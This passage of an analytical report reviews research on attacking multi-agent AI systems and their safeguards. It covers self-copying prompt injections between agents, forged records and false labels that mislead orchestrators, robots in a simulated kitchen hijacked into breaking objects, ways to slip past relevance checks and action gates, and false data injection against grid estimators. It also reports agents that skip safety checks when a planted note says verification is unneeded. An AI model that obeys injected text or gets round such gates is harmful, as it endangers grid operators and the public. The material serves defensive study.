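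Delegation itself doesn't seem to be the main problem. When the helper was the same model as the orchestrator, the archivist's note produced no wrong answers in Claude Code and one in Codex. Weaker helpers may lead to more errors because they leave details out of their reports. With the combined forgeries, Opus 5 noticed the missing reference line in all 180 runs when it opened the file itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96. The orchestrator erred after 21 of those 96 reports and after 54 of the other 84. Wang and Mannby caution that this is only a correlation, and with the archivist's note the same omission did not predict errors.

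In their simulations, five models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote a final answer from the report of a worker that an attacker had tried to fool. The models repeated a fooled worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. When they also received the source record, they made no errors in 780 cases. In a smaller trial on a working product, with 40 runs of each version, requiring the helper to quote the original record cut wrong answers from 15 to 3. Just warning it that the files might be unreliable cut them to 1, so the quotation itself may not have caused the improvement.

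This is false evidence by the definitions used here, because the agents honestly report what is in the files. Giving each agent a unique credential would not help, but identifying whoever writes the records might. If Eastmere's maintenance crews signed their notes and the planning agent could read only signed ones, an outsider could not get a forged note to it without stealing a crew member's signing key.

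These rates do not translate directly into an operator's risk. The researchers forced the strong model to delegate and designed forgeries that only a careful reader would catch, and both choices tend to raise the rates. But they did not tune the forgeries to any model, and a real attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-180 chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 43% chance of at least one success. An operator that notices failed attempts can stop the attack early, but none of these trials measured that.

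### When the orchestrator trusts a label

Some orchestrators choose among helpers by the names they display, which an impostor could exploit. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an orchestrator and four helpers. One helper had a private instruction to ignore a danger, carry out an attack or seek more authority, while the other three served the user. The orchestrator could see each helper's model name, its price tier, or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own family of models, and in some tasks these labels were false. The experiment produced 27,826 valid runs across 16 combinations of orchestrating model and agent software.

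The orchestrator obtained the risky helper's response in 25.9% of tasks when family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The effect on execution was smaller. The risky response governed execution in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed labels. Labels may not account for all of the difference, because the mix of underlying models changes along with the label in Mao and colleagues' worked examples.

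Mao and colleagues found that proving labels genuine, a seemingly natural defense against impersonation, did not reduce harm. They tested it with one orchestrating model, MiniMax-M3, in three agent programs. The score for harm at the end of a run, where higher is worse, rose from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode and from 20.6 to 23.4 in Pi. The change in OpenClaw, from 16.7 to 16.9, is too small to mean much. They attribute the increases to proof making a label more persuasive, even though the orchestrator can't tell from a helper's true name whether its advice is safe.

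Hiding the labels altogether improved 20 of the 24 measures, but final harm still rose slightly in two of the three programs. Verified labels improved six of the eight measures in Pi, so they did not make everything worse.

The result still gives reason to doubt that credentials make an orchestrator choose better. It is less relevant to credentials that a gate checks outside the model. Such a gate can refuse an unregistered helper without signalling to the orchestrator that registered helpers deserve its trust, but the experiment did not test that arrangement.

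The orchestrators acted on the risky advice in 72.0% of cases on average, even when another helper contradicted it. In runs where the orchestrator consulted all four helpers and contradicting evidence emerged, the risk spread further in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. This suggests that switching orders should be checked before they leave the swarm.

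### Instructions that copy themselves

A hijacked agent can do more damage if its hostile instructions include passing them on to other agents. Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Prompt Infection*, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They arranged agents in a chain, with one reading an outside document and the others planning, summarising or editing. The hostile text instructed each agent to set aside its own task, do its part of the attacker's job and repeat the text to the next agent. They paired 120 user requests with attacks on email, PDF and web tools to make 360 test cases. An attack such as a scam counted as successful if the last agent produced the harmful output without revealing the instruction behind it.

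When each agent saw only part of what its predecessors had written, an instruction that did not copy itself rarely compromised more than two agents. Restricting messages in this way also lowered the success of self-copying attacks by about 20%, because a single agent that failed to pass the text on stopped the spread. GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at recognising the attack, but once hijacked it repeated the text more accurately.

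Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one hijacked agent. The hijacking instruction reached all 10 agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average, and all 50 in the largest by about turn 10.7. It spread this way only when it also manipulated the scores agents used to choose which memories to recall. Otherwise, agents stopped recalling it and it quickly died out.

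In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, a widely used program for running personal agents. The attack persuades an agent to save a hostile instruction in the configuration file that it loads at every start, so restarting the agent doesn't remove it. The agent then passes the instruction to others in shared chat channels. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials on five models and spread through up to five agents in succession. The attacking agent could send follow-ups and try again, so the 63% doesn't measure how often a single message works.

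The most effective version, at 82%, had agents recommend an add-on package that carried the instruction. OpenClaw's sandbox, which restricts what an agent's tools can reach, stopped the attack completely. Zhang and colleagues ran their tests with default settings and found that public configurations almost never used the effective controls. The 63% figure therefore describes the typical user they observed and is a poor guide to the risk for an operator who has turned the sandbox on. An adapted version also spread on a second, independently written agent program. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also reports spread between different agent frameworks.

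Credentials would do more to hinder the start of such an outbreak than its spread. If Eastmere's agents accepted messages only from other registered agents, an outsider could not post the first instruction in their channel. But the instruction could still arrive in a maintenance note, and every copy after that would come from an agent with a valid credential.

### The arithmetic of spread

If a hijacked agent contacts c others before somebody cleans it, and each adopts the instruction with probability p, it produces cp new hijacked agents on average. When cp is above one, each round is larger on average than the last. When cp is below one, the spread dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − cp) agents, including the first.

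*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attacks passed from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time. At that rate, whether an attack spreads through a group depends on how many other agents each compromised agent contacts.

| Contacts before cleaning | New hijacked agents per hijacked agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | Dies out after about 3 agents |
| 3 | 0.93 | Dies out after about 14 |
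| 4 | 1.24 | Round ten adds about 9 |
| 6 | 1.86 | Round ten adds about 500 |

These averages assume a swarm much larger than the outbreak. One hijacked agent may infect nobody even when the product is above one, and growth slows as fewer uninfected agents remain. In Lee and Tiwari's simulated towns, infections grew quickly at first and more slowly towards the end.

Faster cleaning lowers c. An agent that contacts two new colleagues an hour reaches four if it is cleaned after two hours, but three if it is cleaned after 90 minutes. This reduction is just enough to stop the growth in the table. Individual credentials do help against hijacking here, because Eastmere can cut off a suspect agent at once without stopping the whole swarm.

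Limiting how many other agents an agent may message also lowers c. Filters and stricter message formats lower p. A forecasting agent that can send only a number and a time can hardly pass on a hostile instruction, but *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that 10 of 15 academic designs for trading swarms pass free text between agents. Lee and Tiwari tested a marker that identifies a message as coming from another agent, which gave robust protection only when combined with other defences. Models can also lower p by accident. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, chains that relied on agents retyping the instruction mostly ended because the models garbled it.

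The average number of contacts can be misleading when a few agents hold most of the connections. Suppose 100 workers talk only to one orchestrator, and a hijacked agent has a probability p of 0.1 of hijacking each of its contacts. The average member has about two contacts, so multiplying by p gives 0.2 and the swarm looks safe. But a hijacked worker has a 0.1 chance of hijacking the orchestrator, which would then hijack about 10 of the other 99 workers. Each hijacked worker therefore leads to about one more on average, which is the threshold for sustained spread. With 10,000 workers, p would have to stay below 0.01. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points to the same result in older research on computer viruses, where the threshold falls towards zero in networks with very highly connected members.

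An orchestrator is therefore the first place to put checks. Sparse connections elsewhere in the network have both advantages and drawbacks, at least for habits that agents adopt from one another. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of agents that met in pairs and earned points for choosing the same word. The agents followed choice patterns that earlier research had extracted from four models, including GPT-4o. Once all the agents had settled on one word, the researchers gave some of them a fixed preference for another and measured how many it took to convert the rest.

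In a network of 10,000 agents with a few highly connected members, the median share needed to overturn the group's agreement was 3% if those agents held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they held the least-connected positions. The sparsest networks took up to twelve times as long to reach agreement. But for most of the models, they were easier to overturn than a network in which every agent could talk to every other, presumably because an agent with few neighbours needs fewer of them to change its mind.

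The 3% is not an estimate of how many agents an attacker must hijack at Eastmere, because a shared word is much milder than a hostile instruction and an agent in this game switches only after repeated encounters. The figure is still relevant to registration, because an outsider who wanted 300 agents among 10,000 would first have to enrol them, and a registry could refuse. An attacker who hijacked 300 well-connected agents that were already registered would avoid that check.

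### Robots in a simulated kitchen

In August 2026, *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) examined the question for physical actions, although only in simulation. It reports 252 trials in a virtual kitchen, with up to three robots doing chores such as putting food in a fridge. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, planned for the whole team. In the standard design, it received every robot's observations in one prompt and chose all their next actions in a single reply.

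The attacker placed a notice where one robot would see it. In the notice, the attacker claimed that a mug and an egg were contaminated and that somebody should break them. An attack succeeded if the simulator recorded the breakage. Most conditions had only five trials, so the percentages are rough.

When only the first robot, Alice, saw the notice, her teammate Bob carried out part of the attack in all five trials, but Alice never did when only Bob saw it. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the prompt. The model read Alice's observations before choosing Bob's action, but they say it had already chosen Alice's action by the time it read Bob's observations. With three robots, a notice seen by the first affected each of the others in 60% of trials, while a notice seen by the last affected neither.

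Across the multi-robot attacks, the robots completed both their legitimate task and the attacker's in 13 of 30 trials. In those trials, a supervisor who checked only the legitimate task, such as whether the food was in the fridge, would have missed the attack.

Giving each robot its own model calls largely stopped the spread. In a direct comparison, this reduced Bob's participation from three trials in five to none, although Alice still obeyed the notice she had seen. But the robots still shared a memory, and after a dozen attempts the researchers found wording that exploited it. They presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food Bob was carrying, and Bob broke it in one of five trials, after finishing his own task.

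Giving Alice and Bob separate credentials would have made no difference in the standard design, because one model was deciding for both of them. Credentials separate two agents only if the software also separates their reasoning. Separate credentials could also mislead an investigator, since the log would show Bob breaking the egg even though the instruction had come through Alice's camera. The log would need to link each action to both the robot that performed it and the inputs that led to it.

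The figures are probably a poor guide to a working factory. GPT-4o-mini is an old and inexpensive model, the system had no safety filters, and the researchers inserted the notice as perfect text, whereas a real camera might misread it. The robots also failed often without any attack. Two of them completed the food task in only two of five normal trials. Attacks delivered through a notice succeeded far less often when they required a longer sequence. Single robots completed an average of 63% of the attacker's steps when the goal was to break two objects, but only 15% when it was to put a knife in a microwave, which took four steps. An electrical switching sequence also has several dependent steps, but this result offers little reassurance because better models are better at completing sequences.

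### Limiting which agent may call which

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 128 papers on agent security and concluded that control-flow hijacking is more likely when agents have more freedom to choose their own steps. One defence is to let a swarm keep that freedom but inspect every message. LlamaFirewall, for example, checks whether a call to another agent relates to the user's objective and is likely to further it.

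In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) got past relevance checks even when advanced models performed them. Relevance is a weak test because a false error report is highly relevant to the job when it appears to explain how to finish it. The checker also has only partial information, so it may be unable to tell a real obstacle from an invented one.

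Their proposed fix, ControlValve, first maps which agents may call which others, then blocks any call that isn't on the map. A model also writes rules for when each call is allowed. At Eastmere, the map might let the orchestrator call the forecasting agent and the planner, but the rules might let it call the switching agent only after the operator signs the plan. In the attack by Triedman and colleagues, a map for summarising a web page would leave out the code-running agent, so the misleading error report could not trigger a call to it. The fixed order that failed in AutoGen, by contrast, gave the dangerous agent a turn in every job.

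Unique credentials become useful against hijacking at this point because the gate must identify the calling agent before it can check the map, and it can't do so if agents share a key.

A map of permitted routes can't catch an attack that stays on them. The planner that adds switch 22 to its plan makes only permitted calls, so only a rule about the contents of plans, or an alert operator, would stop it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a related attack on CaMeL, a defence in which an agent commits to its plan before it reads untrusted data. In a swarm of three such agents, an injected instruction left the plans of the orchestrator and the database agent unchanged. But the agent that sends notifications drew up a different plan, with an extra email that sent job applicants' data to an outsider. The data leaked even though each agent followed its own plan. The likely weakness is that an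 agent treats another agent's message as a trusted request, although the message may contain text from elsewhere.

Fixed routes prevent a swarm from improvising. Jha and colleagues argue that the safety and usefulness of these systems fundamentally conflict, since attackers exploit the same ability to react to unexpected reports that makes a swarm useful. If Eastmere's weather feed failed on a hot afternoon, an unrestricted orchestrator might ask a diagnostic agent to find another source. A restricted one could not, unless someone had already added that call to its permitted routes. Eastmere could add calls for every fault its engineers can foresee, but each addition gives a hijacked agent another route. For unforeseen faults, a person would have to authorise the call, and the transformer would keep heating in the meantime.

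## Tests of AI agents in simulated grids and control rooms

Eastmere Power's gateway can use a map of permitted calls to check whether the switching agent may open switch 9. The map doesn't show whether opening the switch would overload the next cable, because that depends on how much current the network is carrying at the time. To check for an overload, a gate has to calculate the command's effect. Researchers have built gates that do this for AI agents and attacked the gates in simulated grids. Others have put a team of agents in charge of a mock nuclear plant and tried to persuade the agents to cause an accident.

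### What the prototypes do

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a swarm of five agents that fixes problems in a model of an electricity network, such as overloaded lines, voltages outside their limits and areas that have lost supply. The first agent reads the network's layout and lists the problems. A planner, which is a language model, then chooses from three tools, which it is instructed to prefer in this order: opening or closing a switch, adding a battery, and cutting some customers' load. An executor runs the plan on a copy of the network, using a power-flow solver to calculate the resulting voltages and currents. A validator checks the outcome and reverses the plan if the network has not improved. The last agent writes a summary.

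Four of the six planning models, all from OpenAI and Google, solved every test scenario. The two smallest models solved 63% and 44%. The largest network had 69 buses, which are the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Some of the solutions would be hard to carry out within a few hours on a real grid, because installing a battery takes longer than closing a switch.

GridMind (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), an assistant from Argonne National Laboratory, analyses a network and can recommend remedies, including switching, but it has no tool for operating switches. One agent has tools for finding the cheapest safe output of each generator and for changing the load at a bus. A second agent can test what happens when a single line fails. The language models must take every number from the solver. This worked well, but their answers still differed. When asked for the five most critical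 lines in a 118-bus network, five of six models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini gave a different list and a worst overload of 165%. In one example in the paper, the solver reported success although the generators' total output was about 374 MW below the load. The agent pointed out the gap and suggested explanations for it.

Grid-Agent and GridMind both use a simulator called pandapower, according to the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), which rates Grid-Agent's verification as "partial" and GridMind's as "implicit". Neither system sent a command to real equipment, and nobody tried to manipulate the agents in either set of experiments. Grid-Agent's validator uses the same information about the network as its planner, so if that information is false, the validator will approve a plan that fixes the wrong problem.

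### How false readings can agree with one another

Grid operators use a program called a state estimator to help catch false meter readings. It finds the voltages and flows that best fit all the available readings, then calculates what each meter should have read if that estimate were right. If the actual readings differ from the expected ones by more than ordinary meter error would explain, the program reports bad data.

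Suppose two unknown quantities are 10 and 4. Three meters measure the first quantity, the second, and the difference between them, giving 10, 4 and 6. An attacker changes the second reading to 7. The readings 10, 7 and 6 can't all be right, because 10 minus 7 is 3. The usual method, minimising the squared errors, estimates the quantities as 11 and 6, which differs from each reading by 1. The program raises an alarm but can't tell which meter is at fault.

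Now the attacker also changes the third reading to 3. The readings 10, 7 and 3 are consistent with quantities of 10 and 7, so the check detects no error.

Ordinary meter error doesn't expose the attack either. If the unaltered readings were 10.1, 3.9 and 6.0, the first two would differ by 6.2, so the third would be 0.2 short. After the attacker adds 3 to the second reading and subtracts 3 from the third, the readings are 10.1, 6.9 and 3.0. The first two now differ by 3.2 and the third is still 0.2 short, so the altered readings pass whenever the unaltered ones would have.

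This attack is called false data injection. *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) introduced it as a new class of attack. Let z be the list of readings, x the estimated state, and H the table of numbers that converts a state into the readings it should produce. The check measures the size of z − Hx. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by c adds Hc to the readings, and the estimate becomes x + c. *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (2018) proves that the result of the check stays the same, because (z + Hc) − H(x + c) equals z − Hx. In the example, c is (0, 3) and Hc is (0, 3, −3).

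The attacker has to know how the network is connected and be able to change the readings from the right meters. With three meters, an attacker who can change any two can introduce some false readings without being detected. For instance, changing the first two by the same amount leaves the difference between them unchanged. But if the operator secures any two of the three, the attacker can no longer make an undetectable change. Signed readings would not be enough if the attacker controlled the meters or a company that collects the readings and signs them for the meters.

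### Judging a command by its predicted effect

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, August 2026) presents a gate that calculates what an agent's proposed action would do, regardless of the agent's reasons for proposing it. The attacker controls text that the agent reads, such as a work order or a retrieved procedure, but can't send commands directly. As a worst case, Rafy assumes that hostile text could make the agent propose any correctly formatted command.

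The gate accepts only four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a line, cut load, or do nothing. It applies the command to a computer model of the network (a "digital twin") and checks that:

- the network stays connected;
- no line exceeds its rating;
- every generator stays within its limits;
- the load cut stays within set budgets, with a separate one for critical customers.

If any check fails, the gate sends no command, lists the limits the action would have broken, and refers the matter to a person.

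Rafy tested the TwinGridShield gate on a standard 14-bus network, with a random generator in place of a language-model agent. The generator was set to propose an unsafe action 84% of the time under attack, and it proposed 421 in 500 attacked trials. A format check let all 421 through because every command was correctly formatted. A filter that looked for the wording of prompt injections let 210 through. TwinGridShield stopped all 421 and blocked no safe actions.

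The perfect score is weak evidence of safety, as Rafy acknowledges, because the same calculation determined both which actions counted as unsafe and which ones the gate should stop. In the more useful experiment, the gate worked from slightly wrong information. In the table, actual loads could be above or below their measured values by up to the stated percentage, while every line's true rating was exactly that percentage lower than the recorded one.

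| Error in the gate's information | Unsafe actions allowed at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads misread | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| Line ratings recorded too high | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

Errors in load partly cancel out across the network, but inflated ratings all make the grid look safer than it is. The gate still blocked no safe actions in these trials, though it probably would if the records understated the ratings.

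TwinGridShield's calculation took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases, which is fast enough for a network this small. It is fast partly because it leaves out voltage, so it is unsuitable for a common problem on local networks, where solar panels can push the voltage too high. Rafy also used random load errors, whereas an attacker would choose them.

### When the agent and the gate share their evidence

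In *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (November 2026), Xia tested what happens when someone does choose them. The agreement in the title is between an agent that proposes an action and a gate that approves it. Xia did not test voting among agents.

The simulated network is a 123-bus local grid with 26 solar installations. Xia kept the true grid hidden and gave the operator a separate model built from records and readings, so the gate's information could be wrong while an outside program had the correct data. Each test case is a request from two to five solar installations to export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. The limit is 5% above the nominal voltage. About half the requests would push the voltage above this limit, and the rest would bring it within 1% of the limit.

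Xia's attacker controls the readings that the solar installations send through their suppliers' cloud services. The attacker also knows the operator's model and all its other measurements but can't alter the operator's own sensors or customers' smart meters. Such an attacker is plausible, because a 2025 investigation cited by Xia found 46 vulnerabilities in the equipment and cloud platforms of three major suppliers, some of which could let an attacker take over whole fleets.

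A gate that combined a full voltage calculation with the usual bad-data tests approved 3% of unsafe requests when there was no attack. Falsified solar readings raised this to 95%, even though the largest change to any reported voltage was typically about half a percent.

| What the gate relied on | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network model and bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
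| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| The same, after asking the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| Smart meters, used only to look for inconsistencies | 58% | 4% |
| Smart meters, used to recalculate the result, and a trial step | 3% | 22% |

Asking the same source again was useless because the attacker gave the same false answer. A wider margin helped only by refusing nearly everything.

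The gate in the last row finds the four places where the request should raise the voltage most, reads the smart meters there, and adds the predicted rise to each reading. Suppose the falsified solar data put the highest voltage at 1.035 times nominal, and the request will add 0.010. The ordinary gate calculates 1.045 and approves the request. A smart meter at the same spot reads 1.044, so the independent gate calculates 1.054 and rejects it. If a request passes, the independent gate allows a quarter or half of it as a trial and checks that the voltage changes as predicted.

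The gate's performance depends heavily on how it uses the meters. When Xia fed the same four readings into the state estimator, the false solar readings outweighed them, and the estimate moved only about a sixth of the way back to the true value. With both methods tuned to refuse similar shares of safe requests, the estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check. Giving less weight to all the solar data closed most of that gap, but the operator would have to know in advance which source to distrust.

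The 3% figure is optimistic because those attacks targeted the ordinary gate. Xia also let the attacker study each gate's settings, including which meters it would read, and choose the best of 18 attacks against it. One attack sent reports that the solar installations were already running near full output. The model therefore treated them as having little more to export and predicted almost no rise in voltage, so 87% of unsafe requests got through. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the export limits the operator had set. After that change, attacks aimed at the gate still got 20% of unsafe requests approved. The 20% figure is better for planning against a patient attacker, though it covers only the attacks Xia tested.

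Errors in records led to unsafe approvals even without an attacker. Power lines usually carry three phases, and utilities often have the wrong phase on file for a customer. When the records listed the wrong phase for a solar installation, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 12%. The smart meters helped less here because the same faulty records list which phase each meter is on.

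### The cost of refusing safe requests

The independent gate refused 22% of the safe requests in Xia's tests, which deliberately used difficult cases. The refusals clustered near the limit. In a version without the trial step, the gate refused 56% of safe requests that would end within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those that would end between 0.75% and 1% below it. An operator could reserve the extra check for requests that would end near the limit.

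Increasing the number of meters from one to sixteen cut the share of unsafe requests the gate approved under attack from 19% to 0.2%, but raised the share of safe requests it refused from 11% to 37%. Both rates changed because each added meter is another chance for a small measurement error to cross the limit.

In Xia's tests, a wrong refusal wastes some solar power. At Eastmere, it could block a request to relieve an overheating transformer, and smart meters can take minutes to respond. The same refusal rate would then be much harder to accept, so the gate would need a fallback, such as a person with authority to approve the switching by phone.

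### Agents that checked for themselves

In a second part of the study, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 decided on the requests. Each worked alone, with tools for running the state estimator, predicting an action's effect and reading smart meters. Nobody told them the solar data might be false.

Xia expected the three models to fail as the ordinary gate had, but they didn't. A simple script that trusted the estimate approved every unsafe request under attack. The models usually read the smart meters, noticed that the readings were higher than the estimate, and then reduced the request, refused it or passed it to a person. None of the 174 unsafe requests in those runs led to a violation.

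But the models could also skip the check. When Xia added a note in which the company managing the solar installations said verification wasn't needed, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. This attack combines hijacking with false evidence. Neither depends on a false identity, so the note's real author could have signed it.

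Placing the independent gate outside the models removed seven of the eight violations in these trials, including all three that the note had caused, and added none. With no attack, the models allowed only 68% to 76% of the solar power that would have been safe to release, while the gate paired with the trusting script allowed 96%.

Xia then gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as an optional tool, which Haiku used in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making the check compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones were requests that the gate had wrongly passed. Enforcement still matters, because a fully hijacked agent would behave more like a script that never uses the tool than like Haiku. Such a script caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, though without the gate's approval it also released no power.

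### A control room under pressure

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on a team of five agents running a simulated nuclear plant, whereas the grid studies attacked the data and the gate. The agents act as a senior operator, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator and a safety adviser, all played by the same language model. The plant is a text simulation with 14 main readings, such as pressure and coolant flow, and six safety functions, such as removing heat from the core. An attack succeeds if the plant loses any of these functions.

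The attacker can only send messages, which can come from an outsider such as a regulator, someone posing as a manager or maintenance worker, a supplier, or a compromised helper agent that the operators consult. The attacker can send up to ten messages and sees a summary of the team's reaction after each one. Almost all successful attacks worked within three messages, so further attempts added little.

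Lee and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write the attacks. They tested two operator models against newly written attacks and four against 149 recorded ones.

| Operator model | Attacks that succeeded, newly written | Attacks that succeeded, recorded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Not tested | 12.1% |
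| Qwen3.5 35B | Not tested | 11.4% |

The paper's summary gives the range for recorded attacks, 8.7% to 12.1%, and describes those attacks as adaptive. The attacking model did adapt them when it first wrote them, but the recordings can't respond to a different team's answers. The higher figures from new attacks are a better guide to a live attacker. The ranking also reverses with the type of attack. Haiku was the safest of the four models against recorded attacks but the weaker of the two tested against new ones. Some of the runs began with a coolant leak, and the main results don't show how often the team would have lost a safety function in those runs without an attacker.

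False claims of authority were the most effective strategy among the new attacks, succeeding in 37.8% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% against Haiku. Identity controls should in principle help, since a message from a fake plant manager can't carry the real manager's signature. Lee and colleagues switched on the simulator's signature check together with nine other safeguards, so the results don't isolate its effect. With all ten on, the attack success rate fell from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4 mini but rose slightly, from 36.4% to 38.5%, for Haiku.

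Signatures would also give less protection against the compromised helper in a real plant, because the helper could sign its own messages. Attacks through the helper that aimed at a high-impact action succeeded in 28.1% of new sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 47.5% against Haiku.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the safeguards failed to help Haiku because they look for structured requests, while Haiku more often made harmful decisions in ordinary prose. The safety adviser's effectiveness also depended on the model running it. In one setting, adding the adviser cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised them from 33.3% to 43.1% for Haiku, whose adviser often approved requests from people with false authority. These are the study's most extreme figures, and Lee and colleagues warn that they come from a single setting without repeated runs.

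### Would a mixed team be safer?

Of the 149 recorded attacks, 50 defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have almost entirely different weaknesses. They suggest that a panel that acts only when all four models agree would have stopped every attack in the set, but caution that this is a best case.

If each model failed independently at its own rate, about 55 attacks would defeat at least one model, and almost certainly none would defeat all four. The actual figures are close to that, so the result is less striking than it looks. Rough independence is still good news, because researchers have found correlated errors in ordinary tests of language models. But each model faced each recording only once. If a model would fail on different recordings in a second run, the pattern reflects luck as much as different weaknesses,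 and asking one model several times might protect the plant nearly as well as asking four different models.

A panel that needs unanimous approval would also block some legitimate actions, perhaps during an accident when the plant needs them quickly. Lee and colleagues don't report how often any of their safeguards blocked legitimate actions, so it is hard to say whether an operator could tolerate them.

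### How realistic the tests are

| | Rafy | Xia | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the actions | A random generator | Prepared requests, then three Claude models from 2026 | Four small or mid-sized models |
| Simulator | 14-bus grid, without voltages | 123-bus local grid, with voltages | Text model of a nuclear plant |
| Did the attacker adapt? | No | To the gates, but not to the Claude models | In the new attacks only |
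| Safe actions blocked | None | 22%, all close to the limit | Not reported |
| Real equipment | None | None | None |

Xia's study gives the best evidence on action gates, because it tested a gate that could be wrong about the grid against an attacker that could learn from the gate. Its calculations cover single moments, so they can't show what happens in the seconds after a command, when moving many devices at once can make the grid's frequency collapse. NRT-Bench follows a plant over time and tests a whole team of agents, but it states that its results concern how agents coordinate under attack, not reactor physics.

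The control-room tests also ran without people, using a fixed set of rules in place of the human whose approval official guidance recommends for major actions. Attacks designed to get around this approval succeeded in 37.5% of new sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 49.2% against Haiku. An experienced operator might have caught more of these attacks, or approved more of them after a long night of routine requests.

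Rafy and Xia both list tests with physical equipment connected to the simulator as a next step. According to Xia, the US Department of Energy released a testbed in July 2026 for evaluating AI agents in operational technology, which gives researchers a shared place to run some of these attacks.

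## Simulated physical effects of moving many grid devices at once

A gate that checks commands one at a time can miss their combined effect. Switching on one water heater is harmless, so the gate would approve it, and it might approve the same command for 200,000 heaters. If each heater draws 5 kW, they add 1 GW of demand, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Under a standard rule called N-1, a grid must keep running after any single component fails, so operators already prepare for the sudden loss of a reactor. But an attacker who controls enough small devices can cause a bigger disturbance than the largest single failure, choose when it happens and repeat it later. The source is also hard to find because the grid operator sees only the total change in demand and can't tell which houses it came from (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018, *BlackIoT*).

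The evidence on attacks that move many grid devices at once comes from simulations of solar inverters (the electronics that connect panels to the grid), batteries, vehicle chargers, heaters and air conditioners, regardless of which software controls them. None of the simulations includes an AI agent, but they are relevant to swarms because an attacker who took over the agents managing such devices could cause the same physical effects.

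### The first few seconds

A grid's frequency reflects how fast its generators are spinning. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the spinning machines give up some of their stored energy to cover the gap, so they slow down and the frequency falls. In the first moments, it falls at this rate:

rate of fall = (nominal frequency × lost power) ÷ (2 × inertia constant × system size)

The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in spinning generators could supply the system's full power. Suppose a 30 GW, 50 Hz system with an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 3 GW. Its frequency would start falling at (50 × 3) ÷ (2 × 4 × 30), or 0.625 Hz per second, and would drop by 1 Hz in about 1.6 seconds if nothing responded. Switching on 3 GW of extra demand has the same initial effect. With half the inertia, which becomes more likely as solar and wind replace conventional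 generators, the drop would take about 0.8 seconds.

Automatic reserves respond first, and their speed matters as much as their size. *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (Hui, Karumba and colleagues, 2025) gives each reserve a "speed factor", the time it takes to deliver 63% of its full output. By the paper's equations, if the reserves exactly match the lost power, the total drop in frequency is the initial rate of decline multiplied by the speed factor. In the 30 GW example, a speed factor of 0.2 seconds would limit the drop to 0.125 Hz, but one of 2 seconds would let it reach 1.25 Hz. Both speed factors are acceptable in the Australian market the paper studied, where the range extends to 15 seconds.

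If the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect customers in blocks, which is called load shedding. The Australian scheme has five stages between 48.75 and 47.75 Hz. Each cuts 15% of demand and takes 0.4 seconds to react. In the example, the first stage would cut 4.5 GW, more than the 3 GW that was lost, so the frequency would recover. Load shedding cuts power to some customers to keep generators from disconnecting to protect themselves, because losing those generators could black out the whole system.

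A person can't intervene at this speed. Eastmere Power's operator would barely have read the alarm by the time the frequency had fallen by 1 Hz. Human approval can still help before the commands go out, but only if the commands pass through the approval gate and the operator sees the batch's total effect. An attacker with direct control of the devices can bypass the gate.

### Heaters and air conditioners

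Soltan and colleagues simulated an attacker who switches on many household appliances at once. They tested the effect on frequency in a very simplified model of the western North American grid, with nine buses and 315 MW of demand. Raising demand by about 30% pushed the frequency below the generators' limit, and all the generators disconnected within ten seconds. This took only 90,000 air conditioners drawing 1 kW each because the model is so small. The same percentage increase on a grid with 30 GW of demand would take nine million.

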